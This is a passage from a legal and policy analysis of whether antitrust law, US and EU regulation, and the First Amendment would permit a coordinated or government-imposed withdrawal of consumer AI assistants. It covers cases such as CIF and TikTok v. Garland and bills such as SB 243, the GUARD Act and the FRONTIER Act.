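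EU law defers less to a government's order, because Article 101 ranks above the laws of member states. The main case is *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (*CIF*, C-198/01), which the Court of Justice decided in 2003. Italy had set up a consortium of match manufacturers in 1923. The state fixed the price of matches, and the consortium divided production among its members. The Italian competition authority investigated after a German manufacturer complained that it could hardly sell matches in Italy.

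The Court held that a national competition authority must disregard a national law that requires companies to break Article 101. If the law left companies no choice, the authority cannot fine them for what they did before its decision to disregard the law became final, but it can fine them if they continue afterwards. If the law merely encouraged collusion or made it easier, the authority can fine them for past conduct too, though it should take the law into account and may set a lower fine. Article 101 does not apply where a law leaves companies no room to compete.

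If a member state ordered A, B, C and D to sign a withdrawal agreement and settle its terms, its own competition authority would have to ignore the order. If the state instead banned consumer assistants itself, the firms would have nothing left to agree on. But a national ban would conflict with the AI Act, which is meant to prevent member states from restricting the sale of AI systems unless the Act allows it, so a lasting ban would have to come from the EU.

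In 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily forced a general assistant off the national market. At the end of March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned on April 28 with clearer privacy notices and an age check. The order concerned one company's handling of data, and OpenAI could end the block by changing its product.

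### Laws that already restrict human-facing AI

American legislators have mostly regulated what chatbots do with children and with people in distress. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations, but not bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

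SB 243 does not ban any products, and a developer that follows its rules may sell a companion chatbot to a teenager. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, partly because he feared it could amount to a total ban on minors' use of such products.

Illinois went further, but only on therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork but not to make treatment decisions or talk with clients as a therapist would. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. Companies can still offer general assistants that aren't sold as therapy, and people in Illinois can still discuss personal problems such as divorce with them.

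The federal GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, make companies criminally liable if their chatbots engage minors in sexual conduct or urge them to harm themselves, and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Sen. Hawley, 2026). It would also require every chatbot to verify its users' ages, according to Medill (2026), Northwestern University's journalism school. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, but it does not appear to have become law by early December. Adults who proved their age could use any assistant, and minors could probably still use assistants that were not companions. Civil liberties groups call some of the bill's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors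 from interacting with AI*. If courts read "companion" to include any friendly general assistant, minors might also lose access to those.

Other proposals have the same focus. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff have introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks* (Office of Sen. John Curtis) describes as a framework for children's safety, privacy and parental control. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). All the laws and bills described here still allow companies to sell general assistants to adults.

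### What a federal regulator could block

Several federal bills would let officials stop a dangerous model. The most detailed public text is the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90. The secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

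A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. These categories don't include emotional dependence or bad medical advice. They also exclude most of the fraud in the earlier example, because it consists of many separate crimes that people commit with an assistant's help.

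The procedure would be slow even for an official who wanted to close every assistant. To keep A's model off the market for the five years of the model agreement, the secretary would need a provisional order and then 20 consecutive final orders. Covering B, C and D as well would take at least 80 final orders in all, each with its own finding. The secretary would also have to lift an order once the danger had passed.

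The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, so a developer could still sell the public an assistant built on a smaller model. That would be closer than a ban on all assistants to the original idea of keeping the most capable systems away from the public. But the bill defines deployment as making a model available to any third party, whether a teenager or an engineering firm. Because the secretary's power is to "suspend or restrict", the secretary might be able to write an order that allowed sales only to engineers, but would still need proof of a catastrophic risk.

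The newer bills go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with the SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) and the MONITOR Act, which Senator Schiff introduced on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The table adds Amodei's proposal and a bill on emergency shutdowns, which Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes. The table's last column is an estimate.

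| Proposal | What officials could stop | Could it close all consumer assistants? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Only through repeated findings against each large model |
| SAFE AI Act | The release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Only if every assistant's model were that dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | The release of any covered model without approval | Possibly, if officials refused every application, but courts would expect reasons |
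| AI Kill Switch Act | A model in certain emergencies, by order of the Department of Homeland Security | No |
| Amodei's proposal | A model with unacceptable cyber, biological, loss-of-control or automated-research risks | No |

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares this power to the Federal Aviation Administration's control over airplanes. He would limit it to those four risks and add protections against political favoritism. An aviation regulator can ground a faulty type of airplane but does not decide whether the public should fly. All the proposals in the table likewise target faulty products, so a regulator who thought every chatbot was bad for people would need a different statute to act on that view.

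The SAFE AI Act could come closest in practice to imposing the restriction, because officials would set the safety standards that models have to meet. A standard that limited how well a model could manipulate people might exclude many assistants. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, as Hashim and colleagues point out, and it has only one Republican backer so far.

States might act sooner than Congress if it leaves them room. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for state rules. Even the July FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden some state laws on catastrophic risk, kept state rules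 on how companies deploy AI and laws that protect minors. But *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws.

### Who would write the rules

A government ban answers the objection that private companies are deciding what the public may buy, but those companies can help write the ban. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. When Amodei proposed letting government block models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the proposal would be criticized as self-protection, as an antitrust exemption is.

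Like the model agreement, a complete ban would hurt the leading firms too much to look like a plot. But a narrow definition could favor one firm. If the statute defined a consumer assistant as a "standalone chatbot", C could put its assistant inside its search engine and offer it to all 100 million subscribers, while A, B, D and the outsider closed theirs. Under *Omni*, the others would have no antitrust claim against C for lobbying for that definition. Legislators would have to notice the loophole themselves, which is easier when the text is public and the companies disagree about it.

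Licensing is more likely than a ban to protect leading firms, because large firms can afford tests and auditors more easily than small ones. The July FRONTIER Act would have addressed this partly by requiring only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish safety frameworks and pay for annual audits.

### Free speech

Users and any developer that opposed the ban could challenge it under the First Amendment. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that video games are protected speech and struck down California's ban on selling violent ones to minors. Whether a chatbot's answers are speech is less clear. In May 2025, in the lawsuit by the mother of the 14-year-old Character.AI user, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that they were. But people also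 have a right to receive information, and it is hard to treat an assistant that answers questions about law, medicine and politics as merely a product.

The government's best precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that would have closed an app with 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices accepted that Congress was worried about a foreign adversary collecting Americans' data, not about what people said on the app. A ban on assistants might be treated similarly if it were justified by the risk of cyberattacks on the country, but it would be harder to defend if the concern were that assistants are too persuasive, since that concern is about how words affect readers. Either way, the government would have to explain why it could not use something narrower, such as the test results and age limits that plaintiffs would propose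 as alternatives to the model agreement.

If a court struck down the ban, A, B, C and D would again each have to decide alone whether to reopen. An understanding that all four would stay out however the courts ruled would be the same kind of promise that the FTC objected to in the truck makers' contract.

Narrower laws raise milder versions of these problems. A rule that every chatbot must check its users' ages would make adults identify themselves before asking a private question. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes another children's bill, the CHATBOT Act, because it would replace parents' own judgment (Mullin, 2026, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*).

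### What users would lose

A ban that also covered the outsider would cost the 100 million subscribers in the invented market about $5 billion a year in lost value. Unlike a court applying the engineers' case, Congress may weigh that loss against the $10 billion of harm to people who don't use assistants, and could reasonably conclude that the ban was worthwhile. It could also conclude that the ban was not worthwhile, because neither figure includes what assistants might do for people who cannot afford a tutor or a lawyer. Ambrose, who works for a think tank that generally favors lighter technology regulation, warns that blanket bans would cut children off from useful tools, and recommends parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

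Italy's month without ChatGPT is the closest thing to a test of such a ban. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Over the same period, more people in Italy used tools that get around internet blocks, which probably explains some of the recovery. The study covers one profession, and its subjects were better than most people at evading a block. Four firms leaving together would be harder to get around than one firm blocking one country, but anyone who can download an open model could still run an assistant at home. A ban would then mostly keep AI from people with the least technical skill, who may include both the easiest to manipulate and those with the most to gain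 from help.
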